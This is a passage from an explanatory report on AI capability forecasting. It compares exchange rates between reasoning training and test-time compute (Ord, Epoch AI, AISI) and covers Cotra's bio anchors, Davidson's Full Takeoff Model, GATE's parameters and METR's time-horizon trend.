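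Missing knowledge is another limit. Villalobos and Atkinson's rule of thumb excludes tasks that need specific facts, because a model cannot reason its way to a fact it never learned. Developers can partly get around this by letting the model look facts up. *Reusing Pre-Training Data at Test Time is a Compute Multiplier* (2025) tested this with Meta's Llama 3.1 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects. Letting the model search a large collection of text improved its performance as much as multiplying its pre-training compute by 3.56, and adding other test-time methods raised that multiplier to at least 11.

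### Ord's derivation

Ord first published his argument in the essay *How Well Does RL Scale?* and revised it a month later as *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*. It begins with the two plots in OpenAI's o1 announcement, whose horizontal axes each cover a factor of 100 in compute. Over that range, more test-time compute raised o1's AIME score from about 20% to 80%, and more reasoning training raised it from about 33% to 66%. Each tenfold increase in test-time compute therefore added about 30 percentage points, while each tenfold increase in reasoning training added about 16.5, which Ord treats as half as much.

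On straight lines like these, two increases give the same improvement when

*b*ᵣ × log₁₀ *R* = *b*ₜ × log₁₀ *T*

where *R* is the factor by which reasoning training grows, *T* is the factor for test-time compute, and *b*ᵣ and *b*ₜ are the two slopes. If *b*ₜ is twice *b*ᵣ, then *R* = *T*². Thinking 100 times longer is therefore worth 10,000 times more reasoning training, and ten times more reasoning training is worth thinking about three times longer.

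The slopes read from the chart give 4,300 instead of 10,000 if their ratio isn't rounded to two. A later OpenAI chart supports a figure closer to Ord's. It shows the score rising from about 26% to 88% while reasoning training grew 10,000-fold across o1 and o3, or 15.5 points per tenfold increase.

Ord also compares finished models. On OpenAI's charts, o3 matches o1 with about a third of the tokens, as the rule predicts for a model with ten times the reasoning training. GPT-5 matches o3 with about a third of the tokens on GPQA Diamond and SWE-bench. The GPT-5 comparison is weak support for the rule, because OpenAI has not said how much reasoning training GPT-5 had. Ord says only that a further tenfold increase would fit the result.

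From GPT-1 to GPT-4, each new generation used about 100 times more pre-training compute than the last. Ord cites Jones, and Villalobos and Atkinson, for the estimate that matching a hundredfold increase in pre-training takes about 1,000 times more test-time compute. By the squaring rule, matching it with reasoning training instead would take about 1,000,000 times more reasoning training.

Jones's paper does not support this. If each tenfold increase in training replaces 15 times more test-time compute, a hundredfold increase replaces 225 times more, which corresponds to about 50,000 times more reasoning training. The figure of 1,000 is the upper end of Villalobos and Atkinson's range for reasoning tasks. The next table shows how much reasoning training a GPT-sized jump would take under different assumptions.

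| Thinking that replaces 100x pre-training | Slope ratio 2 (Ord) | Slope ratio 1.82 (unrounded) | Slope ratio 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100x | 10,000x | 4,300x | 100x |
| 225x (Jones) | 50,000x | 19,000x | 225x |
| 1,000x (Ord) | 1,000,000x | 280,000x | 1,000x |

The result is very sensitive to the slope ratio because the ratio is an exponent. Halving it turns a million into a thousand. The derivation also combines a rate for mathematics problems with rates from Hex and from language models that had no reasoning training, and nobody has checked whether the combination holds for any single model.

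Ord finds the poor rate plausible because reinforcement learning yields little information for the compute it uses. In pre-training a model learns something from every token, but in reasoning training it may write thousands of tokens to learn whether one answer was right. Ord estimates that pre-training yields more than 10,000 times as much information per FLOP. However, a constant disadvantage would shift the whole curve to the right on a logarithmic axis without flattening it.

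Answers that get longer during training, as R1-Zero's did, could explain part of the flatter slope. If their length grows in proportion to the number of training steps, total compute grows with the square of that number, so 100 times the compute allows only ten times as many steps, which alone would halve the slope.

### What further reasoning training costs

Early reasoning training was worthwhile even though performance rose slowly as its compute grew, because developers had done so little of it. In Ord's illustration, the tenfold increase in reasoning training from o1 to o3 adds only 9% to total training compute. Getting the same improvement without that extra training would take three times as many reasoning tokens on every task.

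Once reasoning training costs as much as pre-training, as it apparently did for Grok 4, the sum changes. With each counted as 1 unit, it is

(1 + 10) / (1 + 1) = 5.5

Another tenfold increase then multiplies total training compute by 5.5, for the same improvement that earlier took 9% more compute. The next tenfold increase multiplies it by 9.2. By Ord's rates, the developer could get the improvement from the 5.5-fold step by making pre-training 2.15 times larger, which would raise the total from 2 units to 3.15 rather than 11. This requires enough text, and Ord thinks pre-training growth had already stalled.

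Ord estimates that by late 2025 developers had increased reasoning training about a millionfold while at most doubling total training compute. Once reasoning training accounts for half of that total, another millionfold increase would multiply the total by about 500,000, which Ord rounds to a million. For xAI, this would mean replacing every chip in its data centre with five new data centres of the same size, then using five years of the world's electricity production. If a company's training compute kept growing fourfold a year, a 500,000-fold increase would take nine and a half years. Jones's exchange rate would shorten this to a little over seven years, and a slope ratio of 1 would shorten it to about four and a half.

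Ord expected that making reasoning training 10 or 100 times larger would produce one or two more jumps in reasoning ability beyond GPT-5, and that the easy gains would then end. After that, the main way to use more compute would be to have models think longer, which adds to the cost of every use. Ord thinks this lengthens timelines, because growth in compute would contribute less to progress than many forecasters had assumed. The argument includes no date and doesn't change estimates of the training compute needed to automate AI research. It implies that effective compute will grow more slowly and that whatever system eventually meets the requirement will cost more to run.

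At least one developer, Cursor, has since gone well beyond parity, with Composer 2.5. This shows that the company thought the gains were worth the cost, although another company had paid to pre-train the base model.

### Whether the slope is fixed

In *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), Epoch AI agrees with Ord that when a model can already solve a task by thinking longer, more thinking often uses compute better than more reasoning training. It also agrees that much of the benefit of reasoning training comes from making longer outputs useful. But it objects to Ord's number, because he read the slopes from a few dots on a chart whose axes had no compute figures, and because scaling trends often depend on details that outsiders cannot see. Ord's revised paper partly answers this objection with a second version of the chart, on which OpenAI had marked the relative amounts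 of compute. The second chart confirms the factor of 100, but the evidence still comes mostly from one company and one mathematics contest.

Better algorithms could also change the slope. For this Epoch AI relies on Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, who spent more than 400,000 chip-hours comparing training recipes. They fitted their results with an S-shaped curve:

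*R* = *R*₀ + (*A* − *R*₀) / (1 + (*C*ₘ / *C*)^*B*)

*R* is the share of problems solved after *C* units of reinforcement learning, *R*₀ is the share at the start, and *A* is the ceiling. *C*ₘ is the compute at which the model has made half the possible gain, and *B* sets how sharply the curve rises. Near the middle of the curve, each tenfold increase in compute adds about 0.58 × *B* × (*A* − *R*₀), so a training recipe can have a steeper slope because its *B* is larger or because its ceiling is higher.

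Khatri and colleagues found examples of both. Using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the ceiling of one recipe from 52% to 61%. In another comparison, changing the formula that turns rewards into updates raised *B* from 1.77 to 2.01. According to Epoch AI, the group's best recipe, ScaleRL, has more than twice the slope of the method DeepSeek used for R1. Doubling the slope would bring Ord's slope ratio down to 1, and a GPT-sized jump would then take 1,000 times more reasoning training instead of a million times more.

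Epoch AI cautions that these experiments used far less compute than o1 or o3, so the numbers don't apply directly to those models. But OpenAI had little reason to make reasoning training efficient when it was a small part of the total cost, so the original slope could probably be improved.

The S-shape is also a problem for optimists, because every recipe has a ceiling and a steeper curve reaches it sooner. Letting the model write up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 slowed early learning but raised the ceiling, so shortening answers to steepen the curve also lowers the ceiling. Using a larger model helped more. Llama 4 Scout overtook the main test model, which has 8 billion parameters, with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute. Pre-training therefore affects how much a developer gains from reasoning training, whereas Ord's rates treat the two as separate ways to get the same improvement.

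Reasoning training can also reduce what a user gains from repeated attempts. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen and Gemma models on mathematics problems and then gave them up to 1,024 tries at each test question. Training most often raised the success rate on one try but lowered it over 1,024. The trained Qwen model used fewer different approaches per question, 2.66 on average compared with 3.24, so it was less likely to find an unusual one that worked. On BoxNet, a planning task that the original model rarely solved, training raised the success rate from 3.8% to 9.9% for one try and from 34% to 51% for 1,024. Cheng and colleagues also found that fitted curves predicted later training better for some training data and subjects than for others, which is a further reason not to extend any of these lines by six orders of magnitude.

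### The falling cost of a fixed ability

Epoch AI also objects that the cost of thinking longer falls quickly. It estimates that the price of reaching a given level of ability falls by a factor of very roughly 5 to 10 each year. If a job costs $50,000 with the first AI able to do it, then at the fast end of that range it would cost $5,000 a year later and $500 after two years.

Its example is FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to solve 27% of them in April 2025, and GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million in December. Each GPT-5.2 token cost more, so the total cost fell only about threefold in eight months, or fivefold a year. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that costs fell in the same range, 5 to 10 times a year, across tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering.

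The cost is falling for several reasons. Developers train small models on the outputs of large ones, teach models to reason more concisely, and write more efficient software for running them, while each generation of chips makes a FLOP cheaper. Epoch AI expects limits here too. A model below some size may be unable to do general work however well its developer trains it. Small models trained on the outputs of larger ones also tend to do better on benchmarks than in ordinary use, so the measured fall in cost may overstate the real one.

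This reply does not apply to the frontier, where, as Gundlach and colleagues point out, the best available performance keeps getting more expensive even as any fixed level gets cheaper. Automated research would therefore come into wide use some time after it was first demonstrated. If a system could do a researcher's job at 1,000 times the affordable price, it would become affordable after three years if costs fell tenfold a year, and after a little over four if they fell fivefold. Two forecasters who agreed about training compute could therefore give dates several years apart if one was predicting the first demonstration and the other a system cheap enough to replace the staff.

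### Tasks that no amount of thinking reaches

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project questions whether a general exchange rate exists. His group's model counts the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 as a 10,000-fold increase in effective compute. By Ord's rates, GPT-4 could make up the difference by thinking a million times longer if the whole increase came from pre-training, or 100 times longer if it all came from reasoning training.

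Lifland compares these figures with METR's measurements of time horizons at different token budgets. GPT-4o, a later model than GPT-4, levels off at tasks that take a person about ten minutes, while GPT-5 can do tasks that take more than two hours. On ten-minute tasks, GPT-5 looks slightly more expensive than GPT-4o, so the extra training seems to have no benefit there. On two-hour tasks, no practical amount of thinking lets GPT-4o catch up, so the exchange rate is effectively infinite. Lifland thinks the long tasks matter most for forecasts.

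The comparison is somewhat unfair to Ord, who already accepts that long chains of thought barely help a model without reasoning training, such as GPT-4o. Comparing reasoning models with one another is a better test, and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has done this on a large scale.

In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) studied 12 models released between April 2025 and April 2026 on seven benchmarks. They allowed between 5 million and 100 million tokens per attempt, often far more than is usual, and let the models submit answers repeatedly. The newer models did better at large budgets mainly because they solved harder tasks and solved them more reliably, and less because they used fewer tokens for the same result. In earlier cybersecurity tests, AISI had found that many older models soon stopped improving as token budgets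 grew, whereas models released since November 2025 could make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than normal.

In a review of ways to measure ability, METR (2026) explains that if better training only made every result cheaper by the same factor, the whole curve of score against spending would shift sideways, and one exchange rate would describe it. METR sees some reason to think that new models instead reach scores that were almost impossible for earlier ones, however much was spent. In that case, a model's training determines how far extra thinking can raise its score.

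Newer models probably had more pre-training, more reasoning training and better algorithms, so AISI's results don't show which of these was responsible, or whether reasoning training scales as badly as Ord thinks. But the results are evidence against using his rates to predict what an older model could do with a very large budget.

Evidence also supports the other arm of the L, where training cannot remove the need to think. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that, on cybersecurity and software tasks, the tokens an agent needs grow roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take. This holds even for the successful attempt that used the fewest tokens on each task, which suggests that long tasks require a minimum number of steps. No model finished The Last Ones, a simulated cyber attack that would take an expert about 20 hours, with fewer than 30 million tokens.

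How much the extra tokens help depends on feedback. On HealthBench, a test of medical answers, every model's performance levelled off within the usual budget. AISI thinks more compute helps most where an agent can check its own work by running code or testing an attack. In one version of the experiment, McFadyen and colleagues told the models whether each submission was correct, which made the conditions especially good. An AI choosing between research projects would not get that feedback until it had run the experiments.

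### Measured rates for recent models

Newer data allow a rough check of the pre-2024 exchange rates. In *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, Ruiloba Portilla (2026) collected public test results to study whether developers could get around a limit on training compute by having models think longer. Ruiloba Portilla did this work during a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has proposed an international ban on training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP.

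To score 70% on GPQA Diamond, models trained with about 10²⁵ FLOP used 111,300 tokens, and models trained with about 10²⁴ FLOP used 1.6 million. Ruiloba Portilla describes this as using 1.4 orders of magnitude more test-time compute to save one order of magnitude in training compute. But the token counts differ by a factor of only 14.4, or 1.16 orders of magnitude, which is almost exactly what Jones found in Hex.

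The agreement is partly luck, because token counts don't measure FLOP. A model trained with less compute usually has fewer parameters and uses less compute per token. If parameters grow with the square root of training compute, as they roughly do when developers get the most from a given amount of training compute, the smaller model would have 3.2 times fewer parameters, and the ratio in FLOP would be about 4.6. But developers depart from that rule, the models also differ in age and algorithms, and most of the training compute figures are estimates by outsiders.

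Comparing two OpenAI models, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, removes some of these differences. They were released on the same day, and the larger one had about nine times the training compute. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, the larger model gained about five times as many points as the smaller one from the same proportional increase in tokens. On tau2-bench, an easier test, the smaller model gained more. The larger model's advantage tended to be greatest on the hardest tests, so a rate measured on easier questions probably understates how much extra thinking is needed to make up for less training.

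At a rate of 15 to 1, an AI that would need 10³⁰ FLOP of training could manage with 10²⁸ FLOP if it thought 225 times longer. A task that took 10¹⁵ FLOP of thinking and cost a tenth of a cent would then cost about 23 cents, compared with $10 at Davidson's rate. For coding with good automatic tests, cutting training compute by two orders of magnitude is within the range that Villalobos and Atkinson considered realistic. For choosing experiments, where checking an answer is slow and expensive, their estimate for such tasks is more relevant, and it allows a cut of about one order of magnitude.

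## The Full Takeoff Model and GATE

The rate at which longer thinking can replace training affects a forecast only if the forecast starts from a training requirement, and few forecasters have stated one outright. The best-known estimate is from Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, which based it on the human brain. Tom Davidson built the Full Takeoff Model on that estimate in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023). Epoch AI used it again in March 2025 for *GATE* (Erdil, Potlogea, Besiroglu and colleagues), a model of how AI automation affects the world economy. In both models, an AI can make up for some missing training by thinking longer, at a rate taken from research that predates o1.

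### A requirement based on the brain

Cotra's report, *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors*, forecasts when transformative AI will arrive, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. According to Epoch AI's summary, the report treats compute as a key bottleneck to progress. Cotra estimated how much compute it would have taken to train transformative AI with 2020 algorithms, then projected when somebody could afford it.

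Nobody had trained such a system, so Cotra looked for comparable quantities in biology, which she called anchors. One is the computation a brain performs while a person grows up. If the brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, it does about 10²⁴ FLOP in thirty years, or about 10⁹ seconds. But the things people build are usually less efficient than their natural counterparts. According to CeSIA, a French AI safety organisation, Cotra's median for this anchor was about 10²⁸ FLOP, and she gave it only 5% of the weight. At the other extreme, the evolution anchor is the computation done by all the animal brains that eventually led to ours.

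Cotra put the most weight on anchors that ask how much compute it would take to train a neural network with roughly the computing power of a brain. In simplified form,

training compute = FLOP per second of thinking × seconds of thinking per example × number of examples

The middle factor is the horizon length, which is how long the model must run on each training example. Suppose a model uses 10¹⁶ FLOP per second and needs 10¹⁴ examples. Training then requires 10³¹ FLOP if each example takes ten seconds, and about 2.6 × 10³⁶ FLOP if each takes a month. Cotra did not know which horizon was right, so she considered several, from seconds to years, and combined all the anchors into one very wide distribution. Her median date for transformative AI was around 2050.

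### Automating research along the way

Cotra's model forecasts when available compute will reach the requirement. In Davidson's model, AI takes over part of the work before then, which speeds up its own development. Davidson also set a more demanding target than Cotra, AI that could do practically all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional. He therefore raised her distribution by one order of magnitude and reduced the probability of needing more compute than evolution from 10% to 4%. His best guess for the requirement was 10³⁶ FLOP with 2020 algorithms.

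The model assumes that AI can do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value, at 10³² effective FLOP, four orders of magnitude less than it needs to do all of them. Davidson had little evidence for the size of this gap and thought anything from one to eight orders was plausible. GPT-3's training run was about 300 times larger than GPT-2's, and he guessed that two more improvements of that size might cross the gap, which would make it about five orders. Comparing brain size with intelligence in people and chimpanzees suggested about two.

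At each step, the Full Takeoff Model calculates the effective compute of the largest training run, which determines which tasks AI can do. AI then takes over those tasks in software research, chip research and the wider economy, and the resulting progress makes the next run larger. If AI automates a share *x* of research tasks, research speeds up by a factor of at least

1 / (1 − *x*)

because people can concentrate on the tasks that are left. Automating half of the tasks at least doubles the speed. If AI also does its half in practically unlimited quantities, the gain is larger, but the remaining human tasks still hold research back. Under Davidson's best guess about how strongly they do so, the upper limit is the cube of the formula, or eightfold. The model also makes research tasks slightly easier to automate than the rest of the economy. With all these effects, the step from 20% to 100%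 of tasks takes about five years. Without AI's help it would take about twelve.

Epoch AI programmed the model, ran the simulations, and published *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*, which lets anyone change the inputs. In 10,000 simulations with varied inputs, the median date for full automation was 2043, ten years earlier than Cotra's model gives for the same requirements. The date depended less on the requirement than one might expect. When Davidson used a distribution with a median of 10³¹ FLOP instead of 10³⁶, the median date moved only from 2043 to 2033, about 23 months earlier for each order of magnitude.

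The Full Takeoff Model already included a tradeoff between the compute used to train a model and the compute used to run it. Davidson calculated that by the time anyone could train a system with 10³⁶ FLOP, there would be enough compute to run about 10 trillion copies of it, whereas only tens of thousands of people worked on the software of the leading AI systems. A developer could therefore train a smaller model with 10³⁴ FLOP and compensate by using more compute to run it. In his example, running the smaller model on enough compute for 100 billion of the larger AIs might produce the output of one billion of them. He thought this tradeoff could reduce the training compute needed by one to three orders of magnitude, possibly more. Including it moved his best-guess date about five years earlier.

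### GATE's settings

*GATE* simulates a world economy in which a planner decides each year how much to spend on consumption, ordinary capital, computers and research. The planner also divides the available compute between training AI and running it. As the largest training run grows, AI can do more of the economy's tasks. The following settings matter most here.

| Setting | Default | Range |
|---|---|---|
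| Effective FLOP needed to automate all tasks | 10³⁶·⁵ | 10³³ to 10⁴¹ |
| Largest training run at the start of 2025 (effective FLOP) | 5 × 10²⁵ | 2 × 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁶ |
| Share of tasks automated at the start | 10% | 5% to 20% |
| Gap between the easiest remaining task and the hardest, as a fraction of the distance to full automation | 0.55 | 0.4 to 0.8 |
| Orders of magnitude of test-time compute that replace one of training | 2 | 1 to 4 |
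| Largest multiplier on test-time compute | 10⁵ | 10³ to 10⁷ |
| Largest possible improvement in software after 2025 | 10⁴ | 50 to 10⁸ |

The distance from the largest run in early 2025 to full automation is 10.8 orders of magnitude, and 0.55 of that is 5.9. So AI automates nothing beyond the first 10% of tasks until effective compute reaches about 4 × 10³⁰ FLOP. After that, every tenfold increase adds about 15 percentage points, until AI can do everything at 10³⁶·⁵. (One passage in the paper gives the fraction as 0.52, which would make the gap 5.6 orders.)

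Epoch AI describes the requirement as a rough central estimate from Cotra, and the range also follows her distribution. But Epoch seems to have used her number without converting its units. Cotra counted FLOP with 2020 algorithms, while *GATE* counts effective FLOP with early 2025 algorithms, and the paper doesn't mention a conversion when it explains the number. If better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given result every year, as the paper says they approximately do, the same requirement in 2025 units would be about 32 times lower, or 10³⁵. If algorithms improve threefold a year, it would be about 240 times lower. Someone who accepts Cotra's estimate should therefore probably use a setting one and a half to two and a half orders of magnitude below the default.

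The default requirement of 10³⁶·⁵ effective FLOP is for automating every task in the economy, so AI research could be automatable much earlier. If AI research were halfway up the model's ranking of tasks by difficulty, automating it would take about 1.6 × 10³³ effective FLOP. The AI Futures Project describes both models as splitting AI research into tasks that AI gradually takes over, but this description fits the Full Takeoff Model better. In *GATE*, progress in software and chips depends on how much money the planner invests in research, regardless of whether people or AI do the work, and automation helps mainly by making the economy richer.

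### How thinking time enters GATE

The trade between training and thinking is part of the model's definition of capability:

capability = *C* × *ι*^(1/*m*)

Here *C* is the effective compute of the largest training run, and *ι* is the AI's test-time compute as a multiple of the minimum. The exponent contains *m*, the number of orders of magnitude of test-time compute needed to replace one order of magnitude of training compute. By default, *m* is 2.

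Epoch AI caps *ι* at 10⁵. It based the cap on the 2023 survey by its researchers Villalobos and Atkinson, which it reads as allowing two to six orders of magnitude more test-time compute in exchange for less training. Epoch AI took the middle of that range, four, and added one more order because the minimum in *GATE* is the compute needed to run a model that its developer has overtrained as far as possible to reduce that compute. A developer who skips the overtraining uses less compute for training and about ten times more for each use.

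At the default rate, five orders of magnitude more inference compute replace 2.5 orders of magnitude of training compute, a factor of about 316. A training run of 10³⁴ effective FLOP would therefore be enough to automate every task, provided somebody paid for the inference. At the rate of 1.5 to 1 that Villalobos and Atkinson found for problems whose answers are easy to check, the same increase in inference would replace 3.3 orders of magnitude of training compute.

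With a training run of 10³¹ effective FLOP, the trade raises the share of tasks AI could do from about 17% without extra thinking to about 54% with the maximum amount. Thinking beyond that maximum doesn't help, because in the model, AI can't do tasks that need more than 316 times the training compute of the largest run.

A second equation sets the price. For each task, the compute needed to replace one human worker is

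running compute = max(1, *N* / *C*)^*m* × minimum running compute

where *N* is the training compute that would let an AI do the task without extra thinking. If *N* is 10³³ and the largest run is 10³¹, the model is 100 times too small, and the AI needs 100², or 10,000, times the minimum. With the default settings, the minimum for such a task is about 1.7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP a year. An economy that set aside 10²⁹ FLOP a year for the task could run the equivalent of about 6 billion workers on a large enough model, but only about 590,000 on the smaller one. Easier tasks don't carry this cost, since the AI uses extra thinking only where it has to.

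The trade may also determine whether full automation is physically feasible. By default, the model caps software improvement after 2025 at 10,000-fold, so reaching 10³⁶·⁵ effective FLOP would take at least 3 × 10³² actual FLOP. The paper cites research suggesting that the time needed to move data between chips could severely limit training runs beyond about 10²⁸ to 10³¹ FLOP. With the maximum amount of thinking, the required training run shrinks to 10³⁰ FLOP, which is within that range.

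### What changed after o1

*GATE* came out six months after o1, but reasoning models had little visible influence on it. Its discussion of training and thinking cites OpenAI's announcement of o1 as an example of longer running time improving results, alongside older examples such as a chess program that searches more moves. However, its compute requirement dates from 2020, and its terms for trading training compute against thinking date from 2023. Its default for the largest training run, which Epoch AI took from Google's Gemini Ultra, was also out of date, since the largest runs had passed 10²⁶ FLOP by January 2025.

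When Epoch AI stated a compute requirement after o1's release, it used Cotra's estimate. Cotra had brought her date for transformative AI forward to 2040 in 2022, two years before o1. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 review of her forecast on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, discusses that change and Davidson's model but gives no newer requirement from Cotra or Davidson.

According to the Astral Codex Ten review, newer evidence about horizon lengths hardly changes the forecast. AI systems can already do many tasks that take people hours, which in the review's view rules out the anchor based on horizons of seconds. The anchor based on years also looks unlikely, because people can split most projects into shorter tasks. Dropping both leaves only a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days. Because the dropped anchors are the low and high ends of the distribution,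 their effects roughly cancel out.

This argument is weaker than it looks, because Cotra's horizon is the thinking time per training example, not the length of task that a finished model can do. One could argue instead that her compute requirement was too high if models learned to do hour-long tasks with far less compute than her formula implies for hour-long horizons. Neither the Full Takeoff Model nor GATE was designed to resolve this question.

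The predicted dates, however, changed a great deal. The AI Futures Project reports that the Full Takeoff Model predicted full automation in 2040 with Davidson's original settings, and predicts it in the late 2020s or early 2030s with updated data on compute and algorithms. For the original model, Davidson's table of best guesses instead gives 2044, and *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* gives a median of 2045. Part of the discrepancy may come from whether the calculation includes the tradeoff between training compute and inference compute, which Davidson said makes a difference of about five years.

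Cotra and Davidson had expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold, according to a 2025 review by John Crox that Astral Codex Ten draws on. Crox compared the forecasts with Epoch AI's data and found that they were fairly close on spending and the price of computation. Most of the error was in algorithms, which improved about 200% a year instead of the expected 30%. Cotra had relied mainly on one study of image recognition and then assumed that progress towards transformative AI would be slower than the study found. She also warned that she had spent less time on this part than on any other. With the corrected growth rates, Crox found that the Full Takeoff Model gives a date of 2030.

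*GATE* predicts full automation in 2034 with its median settings, according to the AI Futures Project. That is earlier than the original Full Takeoff Model predicted, even though *GATE* has a somewhat higher compute requirement. The standard version assumes a planner who knows in advance how AI will develop and invests whatever maximises long-run welfare. Real companies and governments face more uncertainty, which Epoch AI expects to slow investment. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who reviewed the model for Epoch AI, found its parameters very different from those he thought likely.

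### What a tenfold gain is worth

Suppose the requirement stays fixed and reasoning training gives a one-off tenfold gain in effective compute, as Epoch AI's central estimate for mathematics and science tests suggests. The date then moves forward by

months = 12 × log₁₀(gain) / log₁₀(yearly growth)

If effective compute grows 12-fold (1.08 orders of magnitude) a year, a tenfold gain brings the date about 11 months closer. Epoch AI's individual estimates of the gain ranged from 1-fold to 100-fold, which would mean anything from no change to a date about 22 months earlier.

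The same gain saves more time when growth is slower. The next table starts from the largest run that *GATE* assumes for early 2025 and holds each growth rate constant until the run reaches 10³⁶·⁵. It leaves out AI's help with research and any slowdown in growth, so the dates are useful only for comparison.

| Growth in effective compute | Full automation, no extra thinking | Full automation, maximum thinking | Value of a tenfold gain |
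|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6-fold a year (Cotra and Davidson) | 2044 | 2039 | 22 months |
| 10.7-fold a year (Epoch AI's data) | 2035 | 2033 | 12 months |
| 12-fold a year | 2035 | 2032 | 11 months |

Correcting the growth rate brings the date nine years closer, while a tenfold gain brings it about one year closer. This supports Astral Codex Ten's judgement that the arrival of test-time compute in 2024 probably had too small an effect to explain much of Cotra's error. The comparison would change if reasoning training had permanently raised the growth rate instead of providing a single jump.

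Moving the date by even 11 months is too much if the growth rate already includes reasoning training. Better algorithms account for roughly a factor of three in the 12-fold annual growth. A forecaster who extends that trend is assuming that researchers will keep finding improvements that are as yet unknown. At threefold a year, the trend predicts about a tenfold gain over two years. If reasoning training was the main algorithmic advance of those two years, progress was on trend and the date should not move.

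Whether total progress was faster than the trend predicted matters much more than whether the data behind the trend end before o1. Suppose that in one year reasoning training gave a tenfold gain and all other algorithmic improvements together gave 1.5-fold. The total gain would be 15-fold, five times the threefold gain the trend predicted, and that difference is equivalent to about eight months.

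Both models already allow for AI thinking longer, so a user who enters the full tenfold gain as better software counts the effect of longer thinking twice. Only the part that Epoch AI attributed to training, a factor of about 3.2, would be new. At 12-fold growth a year, that part equals between five and six months of growth.

In *GATE*, part of the gain from a sudden improvement in software would not last, because software becomes harder to improve as it gets better and progress slows further as it approaches a ceiling. If software suddenly became ten times better and research spending stayed the same, the first effect would cut its growth rate to 48% of the earlier rate, and the second would cut it by another quarter, to about 36%. This slowdown is reasonable if reasoning training used up one of a limited number of possible improvements, but not if it made further ones easier to find. *GATE*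 acknowledges that a single measure of effective compute cannot distinguish techniques that reduce the compute needed for existing abilities from techniques that create new ones.

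## METR's time-horizon trend and the speed-up after 2024

The Full Takeoff Model and GATE base their training requirements on comparisons with the brain, and a new AI model gives forecasters no clear way to correct those requirements. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, published in March 2025, provided a measurement that could be updated with every new model. It reported that the length of software tasks AI could complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Forecasters could extend this trend to estimate when AI would complete tasks long enough to stand in for research, such as a month-long project.

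### How METR measures a time horizon

METR has more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, each with clear instructions and a result that a program can score. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the organisation pays skilled people to do most of the tasks as quickly as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts as each task's length. For the other tasks, it uses experts' estimates or times from its own quality checks. An AI agent, which is a model with tools and software that let it work in many steps, then attempts each task six times.

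METR fits an S-shaped curve to the results. In simplified form,

probability of success = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *H*)^*s*)

where *t* is the time a person needs, *H* is the model's 50% time horizon, and *s* sets how quickly success falls off on longer tasks. If *s* is 1, a model with a two-hour horizon succeeds on 80% of half-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks. Real results are lumpier. GPT-5 has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours it always succeeds on about a third, always fails on another third, and has mixed results on the remainder.

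An Epoch AI researcher tentatively concluded in *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis* that forecasters could not in practice estimate the compute needed for transformative AI from Cotra's horizon length, the thinking time per training example. Horizon length was hard to measure, and it did not account for ways developers could save compute, such as starting a model on easier examples. METR's time horizon avoids the measurement problem because anyone with the tasks can measure it.

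METR also points out that if all its horizons were wrong by a factor of ten, forecast dates would move by only about two years. A factor of ten is 3.3 doublings, which take 23 months at seven months each.

It is harder to tell whether these tasks resemble research. METR's testers know little about a task beforehand, so their times are closer to a new employee's than to those of someone who knows the project. The tasks are also cleaner than most real work, and agents do worse on messier ones. METR's *Notes* describe a related problem with SWE-bench Verified, where the software's maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed the automatic tests.

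### How fast the horizon is growing

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) recalculated the trend in January 2026 with more long tasks.

| Models included | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| All | 196 days | 197 days |
| Released from 2023 on | 165 days | 131 days |

The time horizon grows 3.6-fold a year if it doubles every 197 days, and about sevenfold if it doubles every 131 days. The doubling time is around four months for models released from 2024 on. Some of this speed-up depends on the choice of tasks, since changing only the tasks shortened the doubling time for models since 2023 by a month. METR's uncertainty range for the old figure, 129 to 211 days, includes the new one.

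METR soon ran out of tasks long enough to measure new models. AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026) gives Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours 50 minutes, more than twice that of GPT-5, which METR had measured four and a half months earlier. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described even the enlarged set of tasks as "nearly saturated". When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

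In November 2026 METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks, some taken from AI research, in an update titled *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly...* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, says some abilities were still improving exponentially. But models did worse on tasks that needed judgement. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful. Newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar" on this kind of task, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

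The exponential trend is best established for work that a program can grade, which is also where reasoning training works best. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on work that a program can't grade to remain hard to establish.

### Epoch AI's test for acceleration

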